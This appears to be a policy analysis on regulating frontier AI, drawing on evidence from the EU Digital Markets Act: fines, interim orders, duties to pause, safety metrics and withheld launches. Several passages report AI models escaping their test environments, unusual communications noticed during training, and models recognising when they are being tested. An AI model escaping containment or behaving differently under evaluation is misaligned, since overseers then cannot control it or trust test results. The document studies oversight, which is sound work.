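Suppose a developer with a turnover of $50 billion skips a safeguard, creating a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. If the authority acts only after an accident, the largest AI Act fine is $1.5 billion, so the expected fine is $1.5 million. Victims could also sue, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If the authority instead fines developers for skipped safeguards whether or not an accident happens, and catches half of them, the expected fine at the same maximum rises to $750 million. Fines can therefore help prevent severe harm, provided they punish the missing precaution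 and someone can detect it.

A developer in a close race may decide to risk a fine, but an interim order would remove that choice. The DMA allows such an order when there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage and preliminary evidence of a breach, though none of the five completed cases involved one. An AI authority could use the same standard to stop a type of test for, say, 14 days while it examined the logs. The order would lapse unless officials renewed it and gave reasons, so the authority could not leave a company waiting for years.

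Access before release would give officials time to use such a power. The AI Office may not receive the Model Report that the Code of Practice requires until customers are already using the model. With access four weeks earlier, the office's own staff could test the model, or at least check the developer's most worrying results. This would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the models escaped during testing.

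A duty to pause could have halted OpenAI's training about two months before the breach became public. Huxiu reports that safety experts who looked into the incident found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and had let training continue. Under such a duty, a developer that noticed a sign like this would have to stop the activity concerned, report the sign, and restart only after finding the cause. Much would depend on how the law defined the sign, because large training runs produce many oddities and a duty triggered by all of them would stop work constantly.

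### Objections to early powers

Any authority that acts before harm occurs will sometimes stop something harmless. A two-week pause that cost a developer $300 million would be worthwhile if it had more than a 3% chance of averting a $10 billion accident, or more than a 0.3% chance of averting a $100 billion one. Officials can't estimate these chances precisely, but the calculation rules out pausing over minor faults. It also supports keeping pauses short, because the cost grows every day while most of the useful information arrives early.

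Capacity is a harder problem. To issue an interim order, an authority needs staff who can read a model's logs within days and lawyers who can write reasons that hold up in court. The Commission's reasons failed in court in the Facebook Marketplace case. An AI authority with 36 evaluators would do better to use its early powers in response to a few clear triggers, such as a model leaving its test environment, than to review every release.

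Delay also does harm that no accident report will record, because a model held back for a month can't help doctors, programmers or the security teams who defend networks against other AI. A short pause seems likely to slow innovation only modestly, though. At METR's rate, a developer that made no progress for two weeks would fall behind by about 9% in task length. OpenAI voluntarily accepted a partial pause of that length in August. A company would lose more if it alone had to stop, so the same triggers should apply to all its competitors.

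Finally, a developer can keep a model out of a market whose rules it dislikes. Apple did something similar on a small scale when it switched off Wi-Fi sharing with its watches in the EU. Withholding an AI model would deny Europeans the product, and the AI Office might lose its authority over the model, because the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market. Yet a model that breaks out of an American test environment can still reach a server in Europe. The EU could reduce this problem by applying the safety duties to every model trained by a company that sells a frontier model in Europe. A developer could then escape the duties only by selling no frontier models there. California has a stronger position, because several of the leading developers have their headquarters and many of their researchers there.

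## What the platform rules changed, and what they cost

The DMA applies only in the EU, so economists can compare EU countries with places where the same companies did not have to change anything. Few studies have done this. Most published evidence consists of counts the Commission collected or figures companies chose to release.

### Browsers and maps

The strongest evidence of an effect concerns browsers. In *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026) used Mozilla's records of how many copies of Firefox people ran each day from 2022 to 2025. They compared 27 EU countries with 43 others and treated the extra growth in the EU after March 2024 as the effect of the choice screens. This assumes that Firefox use would otherwise have followed similar trends in both groups.

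From the fifteenth month onwards, Firefox use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the rule, and 12% higher on Android. Apple showed its browser choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari, while Google showed its choice screen mainly on new or reset phones. Chrome also usually kept its place at the bottom of the Android home screen even when the user picked another browser.

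Apple redesigned the choice screen in December 2024, removing the "Not Now" button and showing the screen again to people who still had Safari as their default. In the monthly estimates, the effect on iPhones had levelled off at about 60% before the change and reached 98% by March 2025. The effect on Android did not rise over those months, so a general European shift to Firefox probably does not explain the increase.

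Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which supplied the data. The Centre for European Reform's *What to expect from the Digital Markets Act* (2024) predicted that choice screens would probably move iPhone users to Chrome, already the largest browser in Europe. The study can't test that prediction because its data cover only Firefox.

The gain is also small in absolute terms. The later effects, applied to the study's average user numbers, come to roughly 1.2 million extra daily users in a population of about 450 million. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* counts six million times people picked Firefox on a choice screen, but many of them presumably already used Firefox, or tried it and returned to their previous browser.

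Vasquez Duque (2026) is sceptical of choice screens in general. In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, he argues that people have misread a study of the earlier Android screens as evidence that choice screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's market share. Google's share of mobile search in Europe fell by less than two percentage points after those measures.

A different kind of change had almost no effect on visits to Google Maps. In January 2024 Google stopped EU users from clicking on the map that appears when they search for a place on a computer. *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, a study in *Marketing Science*, compared 25 EU countries with 27 others over the following year. Searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% as people took an extra step to reach the site, but total visits to Google Maps did not change significantly, and Bing Maps and other rivals did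 not benefit. The traffic figures are estimates from a commercial data firm, but the result held for several choices of comparison countries.

Unlike a choice screen, which shows users rival services, removing a link leaves users to think of a rival themselves. The Commission's July 2026 order on Google Search allows either approach. The Maps result suggests that removing links could satisfy the order but do little for competitors, at least where few people have heard of them.

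The evidence on Amazon is more encouraging. The Maps study cites work by the economist Joel Waldfogel, who found that the ranking advantage of Amazon's own products shrank after the company's designation.

### What the Commission counted

For the other duties, the European Commission's staff document mostly provides counts without a comparison group, and some of those counts come from the gatekeepers' own reports.

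| Duty | What has happened | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before combining data | More than 45% of users refuse at some gatekeepers, and up to 90% refuse certain requests | Whether rivals now compete on more equal terms |
| Letting users move their data | Thousands of people have used the tools, and around 40 companies have connected to them | How many people then switched services |
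| Opening operating-system features on request | Apple received 102 requests between May and December 2025, and Google more than 50 in total; Apple has released solutions for 22 requests, Microsoft for seven and Google for none | How many people use the resulting apps |
| Rival app stores on iPhones | At least five have opened | Installs, which the Commission asks for but the public can rarely see |
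| Connecting messaging services | Two start-ups have connected to WhatsApp | Number of users |

These counts show that companies can use the new rights, a necessary first step, but not that markets have become more competitive. The few thousand people who moved their data are a tiny number compared with the 45 million users a service needs before the DMA's presumption applies to it.

The European Commission's formal review of the DMA, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026), also presents the results slightly more favourably than the staff document does. The staff document refers to "around 40" companies, while the review refers to "more than 40". The review also reports a tangible positive impact "across all DMA obligations". Yet the staff document says that the effects of the rule on payment services are not fully visible, and that app developers who want to offer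 another payment service still can't because of the gatekeepers' steering terms.

### What the rules cost

The Commission gives no figure for compliance spending in its review. It says it considered these costs before proposing the law and expects them to fall as gatekeepers design new products with the rules in mind. Some gatekeepers say the costs are high, but a company that wants the law repealed has a reason to overstate them, and an independent estimate would require access to the company's accounts.

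The review also says that the DMA imposes no compliance costs on other companies, in particular small ones. This is narrowly true because they have no duties under the DMA, but small companies told the Commission that unclear rules force them to spend significant resources claiming access to gatekeepers' systems.

Withheld features are easier to document. Apple kept its first set of AI features from EU users between October 2024 and April 2025, according to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026). In September 2025, Apple said the DMA had forced it to postpone other features, including iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac, and Live Translation with AirPods (Business Recorder, 2025).

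The largest case came in June 2026. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that Siri AI, the company's new assistant, would be delayed on iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date for its arrival. Apple said regulators wanted it to give any rival assistant direct access to people's private data and control over their other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. It had proposed an intermediary, Trusted System Agent, to let rivals use the same features safely, and wanted 18 months to introduce it.

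The Commission disputed this account. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" prevents Apple from introducing new products (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users.

Both sides describe the same condition, that Apple may launch Siri AI if rivals get equal access at the same time. Apple chose not to launch on those terms. The DMA is clearly a cause of the delay, because Apple planned to offer Siri AI in the EU on Macs and the Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the law does not cover. This doesn't show whether equal access would be as dangerous as Apple claims. Early in July, Europa Press' *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"* (2026) reported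 that the two sides had met to look for a way to release Siri AI.

The Commission treated Google more gently two weeks later. It ordered the company to open Android's AI features to rival assistants, but gave it until the summer of 2027 to open most of them. Gemini can keep its advantage on Android until then, which Regnier had ruled out for Siri AI. Google's features were already on people's phones, so requiring immediate compliance would have meant switching them off. Still, the difference in treatment gives gatekeepers a reason to launch first and negotiate afterwards.

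Other companies have delayed products too. Meta brought its social network Threads to the EU in December 2023, five months after its launch elsewhere, and Google's AI Overviews reached the EU in March 2025, about ten months after the United States. It is less clear how much the DMA contributed to these delays, since privacy law and other EU rules also applied. The dates of such delays are well established, but how much users lost because of them is largely unknown.

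The lost traffic that trade associations reported for hotels, airlines and shops is the least certain cost, because none of their figures has a comparison group. AI Overviews, which answer some questions without a click, also arrived in the EU during this period and may explain part of the decline. Comparing similar hotels inside and outside the EU would help to separate their effect from that of the platform rules.

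Google says the rules make its search results worse. The Maps study offers some independent support, because people had to search more often to reach the same service, and their visits to it were 5% shorter on average. The harm to each user is small, but rivals gained nothing from the change.

### The dispute over the 2026 review

In its April review, the European Commission found the DMA fit for purpose and in no need of amendment. Most respondents to its consultation wanted robust enforcement, and a sizeable group also wanted new rules. Some gatekeepers wanted the law abolished or substantially changed. Apple had called for its repeal the previous September, and the Commission refused (AP, 2025).

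Press coverage was cautious. *How is the DMA reshaping Big Tech's grip on the internet?* (Kiorri and Yilmaz, 2026) summarised the review as "progress, with caveats". After Apple withheld Siri AI, Euronews asked in *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) what the measurable benefits were for consumers and founders.

The browser study is good evidence for faster enforcement. Apple redesigned its choice screen after a Commission investigation, and within a few months the screen's effect had grown by more than half. If gatekeepers' first attempts to comply are often poor, weak results after two years may reflect slow enforcement more than bad rules.

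The Maps study is good evidence for the sceptics, because Google made a real change and competitors still gained nothing. Enforcing a remedy that doesn't work faster would only bring its drawbacks sooner. The sceptics are also right that most of the benefits are unproven, though those benefits may still exist.

The Commission could settle more of this before its next review in 2029, when it plans to reconsider its methods. Gatekeepers already know how many people use their services in each country. If the Commission collected those figures for a few countries outside the EU, it could repeat the browser study for app stores, messaging and search.

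### Measuring a safety rule

Firefox's gain on iPhones was visible within a few months, but a rule meant to prevent catastrophes can't be judged by its results that quickly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a safety law, and the law halves it. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the law and 95% with it, so five such years are almost no evidence of whether the law works. It would take almost 300 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the law by 20 to one.

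Comparison groups are also scarce. Developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so a safeguard adopted to comply with California law protects people in Texas and Italy too. Comparing developers just above a law's threshold with those just below it is difficult because only a handful of companies are near the frontier, and some may keep their models below the threshold on purpose.

Authorities therefore need measures that change faster than the number of catastrophes. They could count serious incidents, but a count limited to deaths and major damage would usually be close to zero, and it would have missed the models that left their test environments in 2026 without hurting anyone.

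Near misses are more frequent than serious incidents, so a real improvement would show up sooner. But a good law also encourages people to look for near misses, so reports can rise even as the true number falls. Suppose 100 near misses happen in the first year and developers report 20. In the second year, 60 happen and developers report 30. The official count has risen by half, although the true number has fallen by 40%. An authority could correct for this by having evaluators stage harmless breaches and counting how many developers detect and report. If developers report one in five staged breaches, 20 reports of real near misses suggest that about 100 occurred.

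Time to fix is harder to improve by hiding problems, provided it is measured from when the event happens. The RubyGems incident, for example, became public only after four months. If time to fix were measured from when a company acknowledged a problem, the least attentive developer would look the fastest. An authority with access to the logs could work out when the event happened.

Outside tests give results before anything has gone wrong. Testers should report how often attacks succeed as well as how often safeguards stop them. For example, if testers get dangerous help from a model in 40 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in four of 100 with them, the safeguards stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the next model gives such help in 80 attempts without safeguards and in eight with them, the safeguards still stop 90%, but twice as many attacks succeed. These figures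 are less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested, so an authority should check them against what happens in real use.

A developer can manipulate any one of these measures, but manipulating all of them is harder. A developer that hides near misses lowers its reported count, but its time to fix will be very long if an outsider finds one a year later.

### Withheld models

When Apple keeps Siri AI off European iPhones, users lose a product and rival assistants gain little except having one fewer competitor. Market rules count that as a loss. But if a developer finds that its model can help someone make a weapon and holds it back until it has fixed the problem, it has done what legislators wanted from a safety law. An AI authority therefore can't treat all late launches as failures or all of them as successes.

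The value of a delay depends partly on how the developer uses it. Suppose testers find 12 ways around a model's safeguards in the first two weeks of a ten-week delay, three in the next two weeks and none after that. The first four weeks were probably justified, but the last six are harder to defend unless the developer was fixing what the testers had found.

It also matters where and from whom the developer withholds the model. Keeping it out of the EU while selling it in the United States would leave Europeans exposed to much of the risk. Withholding it from the public while staff use it reduces the risk of misuse by customers, but the model could still escape or be stolen.

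A safety law could require a developer that delays or restricts a frontier model for safety reasons to send the authority a short notice. The notice would state the reason, the countries affected, whether staff are using the model, and what has to change before release. The authority could then compare the notice with what the developer did. In the Siri AI dispute, the public had only two conflicting accounts of months of private talks and couldn't tell whether Apple had offered a workable plan or asked for an exemption.
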